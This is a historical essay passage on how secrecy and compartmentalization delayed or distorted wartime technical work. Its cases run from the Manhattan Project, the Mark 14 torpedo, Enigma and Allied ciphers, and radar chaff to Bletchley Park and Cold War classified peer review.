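Szilard did list others. He wanted to make uranium metal by heating uranium tetrafluoride with magnesium, a cheap and fast method that the project eventually used on a large scale. He wrote that he could have started in 1941 if he had known that Urey's group had the tetrafluoride, but he did not learn of it until the middle of 1942. Meanwhile, the project paid for a more expensive way of making the metal. The case illustrates the mechanism well because Urey's group did not know that the compound mattered to anyone else, and Szilard did not know where to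 look for it.

However, in a September letter to Compton, Szilard (1942) wrote that he had approached a beryllium company about the process "on a mere hunch". The problem he described was unclear authority, since the task fell between two divisions of the laboratory and somebody had to take charge of it. The letter doesn't mention withheld information, though this may mean little because he had sent Compton a separate memorandum about secrecy. Still, his account suggests that an organization without any secrets could have lost some of the same time.

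Szilard also described conversations that secrecy prevented. In January 1942, officials told him and Fermi not to talk to Edward Teller, who did not yet have a clearance. Szilard blamed this for a late start on the theory of setting off a bomb and for a six-month delay in recognizing how pure plutonium would have to be. He also said that the centrifuge fell behind because engineers at Westinghouse could not tell the managers who controlled their facilities why it was important.

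The 1942 papers partly support this. Szilard had proposed an "autocatalytic" explosion, in which the explosion itself speeds up the chain reaction, and he complained to Compton that he could not discuss it with Wigner and Teller, two of his oldest friends. The rule was real and absurd, but it probably did little harm, since the theorists at Los Alamos looked at autocatalytic designs in 1943 and found them inefficient.

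Szilard had suffered under the rules himself, and in October 1942 Groves drafted a letter asking the Attorney General to intern him for the rest of the war. The Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard* says that only a hasty telegram from Compton kept Groves from sending it. That helps explain the tone of the memorandum. It is also as much about power as about information, since Szilard wanted working scientists to advise on major decisions and Du Pont to face competition. His forecasts were mixed at best. He gave the Hanford reactors and the largest isotope plant no better than even chances, and both worked. He thought the first atomic bombs might be German ones made with centrifuges. He also wrote that no scientist had ever betrayed the government he worked for in wartime, but by then Klaus Fuchs had been passing British atomic research to the Soviet Union for more than two years. Szilard's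 testimony about what he knew, and when, deserves more trust than his estimates of the harm secrecy did or the protection it gave.

### The Navy's separation method

The case of Philip Abelson, a physicist, is better documented. He separated uranium isotopes with a simple device made of concentric pipes. Steam heated the inner pipe, water cooled the outer one, and liquid uranium hexafluoride filled the narrow space between them. The lighter isotope tended to move toward the hot wall and rise, so slightly enriched uranium collected at the top. The Navy supported this method, called liquid thermal diffusion, because it wanted nuclear power for submarines.

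Roosevelt had ordered that the bomb be an Army program and that the Navy take no part in its deliberations. Abelson therefore worked on the same separation problem as the Army's contractors, but outside their project. Groves gave the Navy's research no direct help, and by April 1944 he was not up to date on it. That month Oppenheimer wrote to him that Abelson's experiments deserved a closer look. Both of the Army's main separation plants at Oak Ridge were in difficulty. One, K-25, pumped uranium gas through porous barriers, and the other, Y-12, used magnets. Oppenheimer suggested feeding Abelson's slightly enriched uranium into Y-12. Groves sent people to Abelson's plant and soon had a contractor building S-50, a thermal diffusion plant with 2,142 columns, next to K-25's steam supply.

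If Abelson remembered correctly, news of his uranium research reached Oppenheimer through a meeting on a theater balcony, even though both men worked for the same government. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The S-50 Plant*, Abelson recalls being ordered to take a summary of his project to the balcony of the Warner Theatre at eight in the evening. A man approached and identified himself as William Parsons, the Navy captain from Los Alamos. Parsons went back to New Mexico, and soon afterwards Groves and his advisers visited the Naval Research Laboratory.

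But the Army's side had some knowledge of Abelson's work. The Department of Energy's *The Navy and Thermal Diffusion* reports that Briggs's committee evaluated the method in 1940. Bush and James Conant received reports on it in the summer of 1942 and decided it would take too long to make a major contribution. Bush met Abelson in January 1943 and encouraged the Navy to do more. A thorough review early that year favored expanding the work, but not as a replacement for gaseous diffusion, which was better understood in theory. The Naval Research Laboratory's *Third Partial Report on Liquid Thermal Diffusion Research*, on the theory of a single column, is dated April 17, 1943, a year before Oppenheimer's letter.

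The reviewers had asked whether thermal diffusion could produce bomb material on its own, and reasonably concluded that it could not. The MAUD report had dismissed thermal diffusion too, although Frisch and Peierls had thought a version using gas was the only method that could handle the quantities required. But the reviewers missed its value as a first stage. Suppose the magnets at Y-12 can process a fixed weight of uranium each day. If thermal diffusion first raises the proportion of uranium-235 from 0.7 to 0.84 percent, the same magnets receive a fifth more of that isotope and can produce more bomb material.

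To see that Abelson's columns could help the Army's plants, someone had to know both what the columns could do and how badly the plants needed better feed. Before 1944 there was little sign of that need, because the electromagnetic project seemed to be making satisfactory progress. Compartmentalization explains only part of the roughly fifteen months between the early 1943 review and Oppenheimer's letter. Overconfidence in the favored methods explains much of the rest. Groves conceded in his memoir that he would have started sooner and built a bigger plant if he had appreciated the possibilities. That admission was against his interest, and it suggests that the delay did harm.

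The eventual benefit of S-50 was modest. Abelson recalled testimony to Congress that it had shortened the war by seven days, which he thought well worth its $25 million. Nobody can verify that figure, since the end of the war depended on much more than the uranium supply. It is also hard to say how much earlier a bomb could have been ready if the Army had started building S-50 in 1943.

### Enriched uranium and water at Oak Ridge

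The lack of this knowledge at Oak Ridge could have killed people. Water slows neutrons, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 much more readily than fast ones do. Less than a kilogram of uranium-235 dissolved in water can sustain a chain reaction under the worst conditions, while a bare sphere of the metal needs around fifty. Frisch and Peierls had explained that such a mixture would make a poor bomb because it would heat up and blow itself apart before releasing much energy. But anyone nearby could still receive a fatal dose of radiation.

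Richard Feynman gave the best-known account of a safety problem at Oak Ridge in his 1975 talk, *Los Alamos from Below*. Emilio Segrè visited the plant, probably early in 1944, and saw workers moving containers of uranium solution. He asked whether they would handle the enriched material the same way, and they said they would, because they saw no danger. Segrè's own recollections agree in outline. Los Alamos then calculated how much uranium could safely be in one place, in solution or as a dry powder, and Feynman, then a young theorist there, went to Oak Ridge to explain the results. Oppenheimer had told him to say, if necessary, that Los Alamos could not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless the people there understood how the danger arose. The officer in charge thought for a few minutes and let him explain. Engineers who had known nothing about neutrons were soon redesigning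 parts of the process themselves.

By Feynman's account, the Army did know roughly how much uranium a bomb needed, and had concluded that the plant would never hold that much at once. But it had applied a figure that was correct for uranium metal to uranium in solution, where it was wrong. Workers who are given a limit without the reason for it are liable to make this kind of error, because they can't tell when the conditions behind the limit have changed.

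The recollections are weaker evidence of how widespread the ignorance was. Segrè could report only what the people he met knew, and managers or consultants may have considered the problem even if workers were unaware of it. Feynman was speaking three decades later, and his story reflected well on him. The safety instructions in force before Segrè arrived, and a record of who had read them, would help establish whether need-to-know rules had left the plant unprotected.

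Later accidents also make it doubtful that telling people about the danger would have removed it. On June 4, 1945, Los Alamos researchers who knew the physics as well as anyone were testing blocks of enriched uranium in a tank of water. Water seeped between the blocks and set off a chain reaction, which exposed several of the researchers to nonfatal doses of radiation. Y-12 had its first accident of this kind in June 1958, when enriched uranium solution drained into a drum during cleaning. By then the staff had known of the hazard for fourteen years. Knowing about the danger made safe procedures possible, but someone still had to write them and keep checking that people followed them.

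### Xenon at Hanford

Information seems to have moved quickly in the Hanford case. Late in September 1944 the first large plutonium reactor started up and reached about 9,000 kilowatts, a small part of the 250,000 it was supposed to produce. Within hours its power began to fall, even as the operators withdrew the control rods, which absorb neutrons. By evening it had shut down. The next morning it started up again, and then its power fell as before.

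John Wheeler, a physicist working with Du Pont, inferred from this timing that the reactor was poisoning itself. Some fissions produce iodine-135, which decays with a half-life of nearly seven hours into xenon-135, a very strong absorber of neutrons. As the xenon builds up, it stops the chain reaction. The xenon then decays with a half-life of about nine hours, which lets the reactor start again. A leak of cooling water would not have produced that regular recovery. Zinn soon confirmed the effect by running a reactor near Chicago at high power for long enough.

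Wheeler had unusually wide access. He had studied whether fission products might poison a reactor while at Chicago in 1942. He then worked with Du Pont's engineers in Delaware and followed the project to Hanford, so he knew both the nuclear physics and the plant. Other physicists could not easily have done the same. Szilard recorded that Du Pont politely refused an offer to send Fermi to help, and that it also declined when Eugene Wigner, who had designed the water-cooled reactor, offered to move there with his group.

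Wheeler's access explains his preparation better than it explains the speed of the diagnosis. He was an expert on fission, Fermi was also at Hanford for the startup, and the reactor's regular cycle of shutting down and recovering was very hard to overlook. Everyone on the site urgently wanted to know the cause. The Columbia groups had no such signal to show them that they had failed to think of a small bomb. If Wheeler had been elsewhere, Fermi or somebody at Chicago would probably have found the xenon a few days later.

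The fix was possible because Du Pont's engineers had insisted, partly out of general caution, on room for 2,004 uranium tubes instead of the roughly 1,500 in Wigner's design. Filling the additional tubes supplied enough neutrons to overcome the xenon. Wheeler had supported a margin because he thought some kind of poisoning was possible, so here his knowledge of both sides did matter. Szilard had dismissed Du Pont's efforts to make the reactors safer as a waste of men, materials and time, but he was right to want a water-cooled pilot plant of 10,000 or 20,000 kilowatts before anyone built the full-size reactors. Such a plant would very likely have revealed the problem in advance. The only trial reactor for Hanford was air-cooled, with a planned power of 1,000 kilowatts, too little for the xenon's effect to be obvious. The managers had skipped the larger plant to save time, and better communication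 between sites would not have replaced it.

### The break with Britain in 1943

The largest interruption was between governments. The MAUD Committee (1941) had stressed the value of collaboration with American scientists, and that autumn Roosevelt agreed to a complete exchange of information with Britain. By the end of 1942 the American program was far bigger than the British one, and its leaders saw less reason to share. In January 1943 Conant restricted the British to information they could use to help win the current war. This applied the need-to-know rule to a whole country and excluded most of the work on plutonium, magnetic separation and the design of the bomb. The British refused to cooperate on those terms, and exchange largely stopped until Roosevelt and Churchill settled the dispute at Quebec in August.

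Security was only one reason for the seven-month delay. Bush and Conant suspected that Britain wanted the information for its nuclear industry after the war, and they were more suspicious because Wallace Akers, who directed the British project, came from the chemical company ICI. A commercial and political quarrel therefore contributed to the delay, which looser security rules would not necessarily have prevented.

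Britain suffered more. It had just moved its heavy-water reactor team to Montreal, assuming that the Americans would help. The team needed uranium and heavy water, but the United States had contracted for most of Canada's supply, and without data from Chicago the team could do little except theory and small experiments. British officials looked into building a bomb alone and found that Britain could not afford, during the war, the industry needed to build it.

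The American loss is easier to overlook because the program kept growing. Los Alamos opened in April 1943 without the British physicists, several of whom had been thinking about a uranium bomb for longer than most of its staff. James Tuck's explosive lens came only in 1944. An earlier exchange might have brought it sooner, though the laboratory did not make implosion its first priority until that July and might not have pursued the idea very hard before then. K-25's designers also went without British criticism of their diffusion plant until a visiting team reviewed it the following winter. That team included Klaus Fuchs, a Soviet spy, so resuming the exchange also did harm. Groves wrote in his memoir that British help had been useful but not vital. He also wrote that without Britain's active interest there would probably have been no bomb to drop on Hiroshima, referring mostly to the pressure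 that Churchill and others had put on Washington to take the idea seriously.

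## Faults that lasted because testers and users were shut out

The operators at Hanford knew within hours that something was wrong, because their reactor stopped. Faults in a new device are usually harder to see. Designers learn about them from testers who try the device and users who report what went wrong in service, and then they change the design. Secrecy can cut off this feedback by keeping outside testers away, so that only the people who built the device judge it. It can also keep users from practicing with the device or learning enough about it to recognize a fault. Workers at Oak Ridge, for example, had a limit for storing uranium but did not know the reason for it.

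Tight budgets and stubborn designers also keep testers and users from getting faults fixed. In wartime, both often occurred alongside secrecy, so it takes some work to tell how much harm the secrecy did.

### The Mark 14 torpedo and its secret exploder

American submarines in the Second World War relied mainly on the Mark 14 torpedo, which had three serious faults. It ran too deep, its magnetic exploder was unreliable, and its contact exploder often failed on a direct hit. Each fault hid the next, because when a torpedo passed far beneath a ship, for example, observers could learn little about whether its exploder worked.

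The Mark 6 exploder, which set off the torpedo's warhead, was a closely guarded secret. Warships had armored sides but weak bottoms, so the Mark 6 was designed to set off the warhead under the keel and break it. It detected the ship by sensing how the steel hull distorted the earth's magnetic field. It also had a contact mechanism for direct hits.

The Naval Torpedo Station at Newport, Rhode Island, began work on the magnetic exploder in June 1922. In May 1926 it fired two torpedoes with the new device at an old submarine. One passed underneath without exploding and the other sank it, according to The Submarine Review's *A New Perspective*. Newport reported to the Bureau of Ordnance, the Navy office in charge of weapons. *Torpedoes*, a chapter of the Bureau's official history, gives a more favorable account, in which the first shot sank the submarine. It also says the Navy never made another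 destructive test of the exploder before the war.

For most of the next fifteen years, the crews who would depend on the exploder did not know it existed. The Navy gave them the Mark 5, a dummy identical except that it lacked the magnetic feature. At Newport, a selected group assembled and tested the exploder in seclusion, and even the men working on the mechanism had only a vague idea of what it was. The Destroyer History Foundation has published the memories of someone who grew up at the station and asked his father about a workshop with painted-over windows. His father told him it was a special operation he was not privileged to know about. He found out what was inside when the staff opened the windows in warm weather.

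The Bureau feared that other navies would redesign their hulls or invent countermeasures if they heard about the device. But Britain, Germany and Italy all developed their own magnetic exploders before the war, and Japan had considered the idea and thought it impractical.

In 1939 Newport reported that some exploders were going off early for reasons it could not explain. The Bureau's chief arranged for a physicist to visit. In about a week he and his assistants found four causes, and he told the Bureau that the engineers were not using proper tests. This is perhaps the best evidence that the seclusion did harm, since newcomers quickly found problems that insiders had missed. The corrections the Bureau ordered were not enough. In the summer of 1941 its new chief, Admiral William Blandy, finally let selected officers train on the exploder and issued a limited number to the fleet, but by then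 there was little time left for peacetime trials.

### Nets, cliffs and disputed reports

Submarine crews exposed the depth fault first. A torpedo's depth gear sensed the pressure of the surrounding water, which rises with depth. But water flowing past a fast torpedo presses less on parts of its skin than still water at the same depth would. The gear therefore registered too shallow a depth and steered the torpedo down. Newport checked the depth with a recorder that also sensed pressure. The flow reduced the pressure at the recorder by almost the same amount, so the two instruments agreed on the wrong depth.

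Milford, who wrote a history of American torpedoes for *The Submarine Review* in the 1990s, notes that testing the depth recorder in a tank of still water would not have exposed the problem. The error appears only when the torpedo is moving and grows with the square of its speed, so it was nearly twice as large at 46 knots as at 33. The warheads were also heavier than the practice heads used in Newport's trials, so torpedoes carrying them ran deeper still. Newport occasionally fired a torpedo through a net, which measures depth directly, but the staff trusted the recorder when the two disagreed.

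Users had given a warning in 1938, when about half the torpedoes in a destroyer exercise off California malfunctioned. Many came up from water 90 feet deep with mud on their heads. The Bureau sent an officer, who gave more weight to signs of poor maintenance than to the mud.

By June 1942 Pacific submarines had fired more than 800 torpedoes in combat, about a year's production, with little to show for it. Newport's own trials in October 1941 had suggested that the Mark 14 ran four feet too deep, but the Bureau did not tell all the submarine forces until the end of April 1942. Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who had just taken command of the submarines in the Southwest Pacific, decided to measure the error himself. On June 20 the submarine *Skipjack* fired three torpedoes at a fishing net near Albany, Western Australia. According to Oz at War's *USS SAURY SS-189*, two torpedoes set for 10 feet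 went through the net at 18 and 25 feet. The third, set to run at the surface, bounced off the harbor floor and went through at 11 feet. The average error was just over 11 feet.

The Bureau rejected the results, partly because it thought the torpedoes had been improperly balanced. On July 18 the submarine *Saury* repeated the experiment. The Naval Historical Society of Australia reports five shots, all of which ran deep, while WW2DB, an online database of the war, lists four, one of which missed the net. Admiral Ernest King, the head of the Navy, intervened, and Newport tested again. On August 1, eight months after the United States entered the war, the Bureau told the fleet to expect a ten-foot error, so crews could now compensate by setting their torpedoes shallower.

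Running the torpedoes shallower exposed the second fault, which made many of them explode before they reached their targets. Submariners thought this happened to about 10 percent of their shots, while the Bureau estimated no more than 2 percent. An early explosion could look like a hit through a periscope. On April 9, 1943, the submarine *Tunney* fired ten torpedoes at three Japanese aircraft carriers from close range. Cox (2017) says in *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* that seven would have hit if they had not exploded early.

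The Navy had done most of its testing at one magnetic latitude, which was part of the trouble. The exploder responded to changes in the horizontal part of the magnetic field, and it worked best where the earth's field is steep. The field is fairly steep at Newport, but it flattens toward the magnetic equator, and American submarines did much of their fighting in the tropics.

Peacetime crews could have found this fault. They practiced by firing torpedoes underneath ships, to avoid damaging the ships or the torpedoes. This was an excellent way to test a magnetic sensor, though it was no help in finding the depth error. *Torpedoes* concedes that the fleet could have provided many such trials if it had received the exploder earlier.

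Once the war began, the users also withheld information from the designers. The captain of *Sargo* turned off his magnetic exploders on his first war patrol and got into considerable trouble for it. Other captains later turned theirs off without permission. Cox says some of them exaggerated the size of their targets in their reports to explain why they had used more torpedoes on each one. A report from the Pearl Harbor submarine command in mid-1943 listed only nine contact exploder failures among more than 1,800 torpedoes. The Bureau was too slow to believe the crews, but the figures it received were reassuring.

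Lockwood, who by then commanded the submarines at Pearl Harbor, got better evidence from American codebreakers, who had read Japanese messages describing torpedoes that exploded early. He took these messages and his captains' reports to Admiral Chester Nimitz, who ordered the magnetic feature turned off on June 24, 1943. (The Bureau's history gives July 24, but Milford and Cox both give the earlier date.) Rear Admiral Ralph Christie, who had worked on the exploder at Newport and now commanded the submarines in the Southwest Pacific, kept using the feature there for months longer. He wrote "We are licked" in his diary when he finally gave in.

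Crews now depended on the contact mechanism, which had the third fault. On July 24 *Tinosa* attacked a large Japanese tanker with fifteen torpedoes. Her captain claimed twelve hits, but only the first two salvos produced explosions, and he took his last torpedo home for inspection. Lockwood's men fired torpedoes at a cliff in Hawaii and dropped warheads without live explosive onto steel plates. They found that a square hit could bend the firing pin's guides or jam the pin, while a glancing hit was more likely to set off the warhead. The design had worked at 33.5 knots, but the forces were almost twice as great at 46.3 knots. Lighter firing pins solved the problem in September 1943, about 21 months after Pearl Harbor.

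### Secrecy, thrift and pride at Newport

Secrecy explains the magnetic fault much better than it explains the depth and contact faults. Crews had used the faulty depth gear in peacetime, but the fault lasted because Newport trusted a bad instrument and an investigator discounted what the destroyer crews had seen. Crews had also had the contact mechanism for years, since it was in the Mark 5. They missed its weakness because nobody fired fast torpedoes at hard targets.

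The Navy avoided such tests largely because of their cost. A torpedo cost about $10,000, and the U.S. Naval Undersea Museum puts Newport's research budget in the 1930s at about $50,000 a year. But the Bureau protected the magnetic exploder from cuts more than it protected other torpedo work, so a tight budget is a weaker excuse for that device.

Milford also blames Newport's isolation. Newport had held a monopoly on American torpedo development and production since 1923, and politicians who wanted to keep jobs in New England defended it. Few outside engineers could question its work, and the staff came to see themselves as the only experts. Secrecy made this worse. In 1943 Blandy rebuked Newport because apparently nobody there or in the Bureau had questioned a design that had not been tested realistically. His anger was justified, but his own Bureau had helped ensure that very few people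 knew enough to question the design.

Other navies' experience also suggests that American security rules did not cause all of the Mark 14's faults. German submarine torpedoes had nearly the same three problems, and Germany's shore establishment was similarly slow to respond. Germany eventually court-martialed four senior officers over the torpedo problems. The British navy also had trouble with its magnetic exploder but quickly abandoned it.

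Japan's Type 93 torpedo, by comparison, was both very secret and very reliable. It burned its fuel with pure oxygen, which gave it great range. Its handlers concealed the oxygen so well that most sailors on the same ship knew its container only as a "secondary air tank". The secret did leak in 1940, when a Japanese informant described the torpedo to the US naval attaché in Tokyo, but the Bureau of Ordnance dismissed the report. The handlers were highly trained, and the Japanese navy fired live torpedoes at real target ships before the war. The people who had to make the torpedo reliable therefore knew how it worked, even though most of the sailors around them did not.

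The US Navy also brought outsiders into its secret radar work. In 1937 the Naval Research Laboratory disclosed all of that work to the Army Signal Corps and Bell Telephone Laboratories, and in 1938 it brought in the Radio Corporation of America. The Bureau of Ordnance itself let three companies help develop its secret fire-control equipment. Newport could have had more outside help without publishing anything.

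### Two navies investigate their ciphers

A broken cipher is even harder to notice than a bad torpedo, because the enemy tries to hide that he is reading it. Someone who wants to know whether a cipher is secure can ask skilled codebreakers to attack it, or compare what the enemy seems to know with what their own side has sent by radio. Both methods require pooling information that security officers normally keep apart.

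German forces encrypted much of their radio traffic with Enigma, a machine whose rotors scrambled each letter differently. From 1940, British codebreakers at Bletchley Park read a growing share of it. Ratcliff's *Delusions of Intelligence* reports that in March 1944 they had worked out the keys for more than half of a large set of air force, army and other messages, including 62 percent of the air force's and 30 percent of the army's. Yet German investigators repeatedly declared Enigma secure.

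Germany's army, navy, air force, high command and Foreign Ministry each had their own codebreakers. Ratcliff describes the result in a chapter title as "compartmentalization and competition". According to Publishers Weekly's review of her book, *Delusions of Intelligence*, she argues that the agencies became increasingly unwilling to share even basic information. An investigator in one service would have found it hard to collect suspicious cases from the others or get their best people to attack Enigma.

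The German navy had good reasons for suspicion in the spring of 1943. Allied destroyers had found a German supply submarine refueling an Italian one in a remote part of the Atlantic. German codebreakers had also obtained an Allied estimate that about twenty submarines were in an area where there were eighteen. The navy's commander, Admiral Karl Dönitz, asked Vice Admiral Erhard Maertens to investigate. An account on the website Weapons and Warfare notes that Maertens had investigated before, so Dönitz was relying on a man who would have had to overturn his own earlier conclusion.

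In August an agent inside the US Navy warned the German submarine command that the Americans were reading Enigma. According to Times Higher Education's *Misplaced trust in signal security* (2007), another review of Ratcliff's book, the Germans did little in response. Their wartime code makers did not accept that Enigma had been broken until Britain announced it in 1974.

Divided agencies were only part of the problem. Allied commanders disguised the source of their intelligence, for instance by sending an aircraft to "discover" a ship that codebreakers had already located. Radar and radio direction-finding could also explain many Allied successes. The investigators believed Enigma was practically impossible to break, so almost any other explanation seemed more plausible to them. A single German agency with the same belief might have made the same mistake.

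### Naval Cypher No. 3

Britain made a similar mistake with the cipher that protected Atlantic convoys. To use Naval Cypher No. 3, a clerk looked up a number for each word or phrase in a codebook, then combined it with figures from a second table to hide it. If several messages used the same stretch of the table, codebreakers could compare them and work out the figures. German codebreakers could usually read parts of a message when three overlapped, and sometimes when only two did. Heavy convoy traffic overloaded the cipher and made overlaps common. If clerks start at random points in a table of fixed length, doubling the traffic roughly quadruples the number of overlapping pairs.

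The German navy's codebreaking service, the B-Dienst, broke into the cipher in March 1942, according to The Independent's *Revealed*. By December it was reading 80 percent of the messages. Extra British precautions then shut it out until February 1943. After that, it sometimes read convoy orders ten or twenty hours before the ships moved.

The Admiralty had a section of ten people to protect its ciphers, but they depended on Bletchley for expertise. Bletchley assigned two people to the job, and one of them, Edward Travis, headed the whole organization and had little time for it. They took five months to find out that the Germans were reading the cipher, but most of the fifteen-month delay came afterward, when the navy took about ten more months to replace it.

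The rest of the delay may have been partly because nobody had strong enough proof to justify replacing a cipher across an ocean. *Confirmed Cases of Allied Cipher Compromise in 1942*, an appendix to a US Navy history, lists examples from a British report of June 1943. In these cases, the Germans had repeated the contents of Allied messages 2 to 20 days later, often about events such as a sinking or a ship's departure. The repeats were worrying, but much of the information was out of date by the time it reached the submarines.

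American codebreakers found the proof with some difficulty. During the winter of 1942–43 the Atlantic Section, the US Navy group that worked on German submarine messages, noticed that Dönitz often told his submarines to expect convoys. On February 18 he repositioned several groups within half an hour, and they then successfully attacked convoy ON 166. The section suspected a broken cipher, but spies, aircraft or ordinary radio chatter could also have given the convoy away.

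To settle the question, the analysts needed to match a German message with the Allied dispatch it was based on. They had the German messages they could decipher, but not the orders that routed and diverted convoys. *Compromise of Allied Codes and Ciphers by German Naval Communication Intelligence*, a chapter of the same Navy history, says that they "had had to fight even for daily convoy position estimates". British and American communications were so tangled that perhaps nobody had a complete file of what the Allies had sent.

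In mid-May 1943 the section deciphered three German messages about convoys HX 237 and SC 129. This time it gained access to the Navy's convoy files and found the dispatches that had supplied the information. King's headquarters accepted the evidence, and on June 10 the Allies introduced Naval Cipher No. 5. Suspicious messages appeared again in September, and in October the section proved that the Germans were reading some of the new cipher too. The first investigation took about three months from suspicion to proof, and the second about one. Access to the convoy files probably helped, although the later German messages may also have been easier to trace.

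It is hard to say how many ships were lost because of the delay. The Independent connects it with the sinking of 1,100 ships in the Atlantic in 1942 and the deaths of 10,000 people, but the cipher can't have caused all of those losses. Germany had many more submarines at sea than before, and Bletchley could not read the submarines' main Enigma cipher for most of that year. The Navy history says only that the German success undoubtedly increased losses and so helped to lengthen the war.

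The Allies did have clearer evidence than Maertens had, because the German messages sometimes contained details that could have come only from one particular dispatch. But the Allied analysts had also spent months with half of the evidence, and they got the other half only when someone gave them access to the files.

### Radar-jamming foil

British and German researchers both discovered that strips of metal foil could confuse radar. A strip about half as long as the radar's wavelength reflects its signal strongly, so a cloud of strips can look like a formation of bombers or hide a real one. The encyclopedia article *Chaff (countermeasure)* gives 27 by 2 centimeters as the best size for the British strips, which suited the German Würzburg radar, whose wavelength was about 53 centimeters. The British called the strips Window, and the Germans called them Düppel, after the estate where they first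 tested them in about 1942.

Neither side wanted to be the first to drop radar-jamming strips, since the enemy could copy the idea after picking one up off the ground. British trials in 1942 also showed that the strips, which the British called Window, disrupted the radar in Britain's own night fighters, and commanders wanted a better set before they risked German retaliation. R. V. Jones, who ran scientific intelligence at the Air Ministry, argued for using Window sooner. The Royal Air Force finally used it over Hamburg on the night of July 24, 1943, and lost 12 of 791 bombers, or 1.5 percent, far below its usual losses over Germany.

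Some British bomber crews therefore died because of the months of waiting, though nobody can give a reliable number. The Germans would presumably have adapted to Window sooner if they had met it sooner, so one can't simply apply the Hamburg loss rate to the previous year's raids. Smithsonian Magazine's *Fred Whipple figured out how to hide airplanes from enemy radar* (2023) reports an estimate that American foil saved 600 heavy bomber crews in Europe and 200 in the Pacific. That estimate covers the foil in use and is little help in working out the losses from the British delay, but it gives some idea of how valuable the method was.

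German leaders held back the weapon and also kept their own side from preparing for it. Hermann Göring, the head of the air force, is said to have stopped further work because he feared that the British would hear of the idea. German radar engineers so had no adequate answer ready at Hamburg, and their operators had not trained for screens full of false echoes. Once the secret was out, the Germans adapted within months. They sent single-engine fighters to hunt by eye over the burning cities, and equipped night fighters with SN-2, a radar whose longer wavelength made the existing strips less effective. Some of this was under way before Hamburg, but the engineers would clearly have benefited from another year.

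The ban protected very little, because the British already had the idea. The secrecy around the Mark 6 was similar, since other navies were building their own magnetic exploders. In both cases officials gave more weight to what an enemy might learn from a leak than to what secrecy kept their own engineers from learning.

Britain's caution was easier to defend. Its researchers had tested the foil strips against British radar and knew what needed fixing before Britain used them. The delay gave Britain time to improve its defenses, and when the Germans dropped foil in their raids on Britain in early 1944, as British commanders had feared, they had few bombers left.

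### Pooled work behind Bletchley's fence

Bletchley Park stayed secret from the public for almost thirty years after the war, which few programs have matched. About 10,000 people worked there at its peak. Grey, in *Decoding Organization*, uses it as a case study of organizations in general. Lamont (2012), citing Grey's book in *From Bletchley Park to NICE*, notes that three-quarters of the staff were women. The famous mathematicians were a small part of the staff, which also included machine operators, translators, clerks and people who maintained enormous card indexes.

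Bletchley also had internal boundaries, which made it less open on the inside than Los Alamos. Most of the staff knew little about what went on in the next building, and according to Knowledge Hub's *Can Britain's best kept secret teach us about open collaboration?*, "no one was allowed to know everything".

Britain brought the work on many enemy ciphers together at Bletchley Park, which helped codebreakers attack Enigma. To break it, they usually needed a crib, a piece of text they could guess was in the message. German units sometimes sent the same weather report or warning in both Enigma and a simpler cipher. If one group at Bletchley read the simpler version, it could pass the text to the group attacking Enigma. The translators' card indexes supplied further guesses, such as an officer's correct title or the usual opening of a report. In Germany, the equivalent groups might well have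 belonged to rival ministries that didn't know each other's needs.

People at Bletchley could also go around their managers when the system failed. In October 1941 they were short of clerks and typists because secrecy made it hard for the codebreakers to explain their needs to the officials who controlled staffing. Alan Turing and three colleagues could write directly to Winston Churchill for help because he already knew about their work, and he ordered that they get what they needed.

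Mistakes in codebreaking are also unusually easy to catch, because a message decrypted with the wrong Enigma setting comes out as nonsense instead of German. Newport had no comparable check, since a torpedo that ran too deep looked perfect on the recorder. Bletchley might have caught most of its decryption errors even with less sharing, although it would have solved fewer messages. Its record shows that an organization can keep its work from outsiders and still learn quickly from its mistakes, but the nature of codebreaking made that easier.

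Naval Cypher No. 3 shows how much this depended on the task. The people who checked British ciphers worked behind the same outer boundary as the people who broke German ones, so that boundary can't explain why the checkers did so much worse. There were two checkers, one of them far too busy, and the evidence they needed was scattered through the convoy records of two navies. Their mistakes were also harder to notice than a codebreaker's, which produced nonsense. If they wrongly concluded that the cipher was safe, the signals went out as usual, and a convoy that met a submarine might have been unlucky.

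## Peer review inside classified programs after 1945

After the war, secret research became permanent in the United States, and its managers needed a more regular way to find mistakes than Britain had used for its convoy cipher. In open science, independent experts review work before a journal publishes it, and rivals anywhere can then try to repeat or refute it. Weapons scientists could not use either check in the normal way, so they built their own versions inside the secrecy boundary. How well these worked depended on who could review the research, how much the reviewers saw and what they could stop.

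### Secret journals and conferences

Westwick (2000), in *Secret Science*, describes the American national laboratories of the Cold War as a classified community with its own secret conferences, publications and interlocking committees. In his account, its scientists accepted secrecy for pragmatic and patriotic reasons. They also helped run it. John Manley, who had collected results for Oppenheimer's theorists in 1942, explained to other physicists after the war how papers were declassified. Manley (1950), in *Secret science*, presented scientists as the referees between security and openness in the atomic energy program.

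The editor of a classified journal can send a manuscript only to people with clearances, and a referee may not be allowed to see data from another compartment. Referees for both classified and open journals can keep a bad paper out, but they can't stop the program that produced it. The two kinds of journal differ more after publication, when an open paper may reach hundreds of specialists and a classified one a few dozen.

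If each reader has a 2 percent chance of noticing a particular error, the chance that somebody notices it is 98 percent with 200 readers but only 33 percent with 20. If the 20 are unusually well qualified and each has a 10 percent chance, the figure rises to 88 percent. A small secret readership can therefore be good enough if it includes highly qualified people. But Quist also warns that people who never face the best reviewers in the world may gradually lower their own standards.

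### Livermore as a rival to Los Alamos

In 1952 the government opened a second nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, after Edward Teller and others had campaigned for one. A rival laboratory has some advantages over a journal referee. Its staff design the same kind of device full time, can run their own calculations, and stand to gain from finding a fault. But rival laboratories also compete for the same money, so each can dismiss the other's criticism as self-interest.

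Neither laboratory could veto the other's designs. Officials in Washington chose between them, and until 1992 a nuclear test could show whether the designers had been right. The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) calls such a test "in some sense the ultimate 'peer review'" of a design's performance. Two tests in the same series in 1954 showed that the designers' predictions were badly wrong, although cleared experts had examined both designs. In March, the Los Alamos device in the Castle Bravo test exploded with a force of 15 megatons, about two and a half times what its designers expected, largely because they had assumed that one isotope of lithium would contribute almost nothing. Livermore's device produced only about a tenth of its predicted yield.

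When the United States stopped nuclear testing, the laboratories had to rely much more on expert review, both within each laboratory and between them. The National Academies committee found that for most of these reviews, Livermore and Los Alamos had no written guidance on when one was necessary, who should take part or what should happen to the findings. The exceptions were major reviews, such as those for the annual assessment of the weapons stockpile. Sandia, the third weapons laboratory, had useful written guidance. If nobody has decided when a review is necessary, the designers who most need one may be able to avoid it, even if good scientists can review one another's work well without written guidance.

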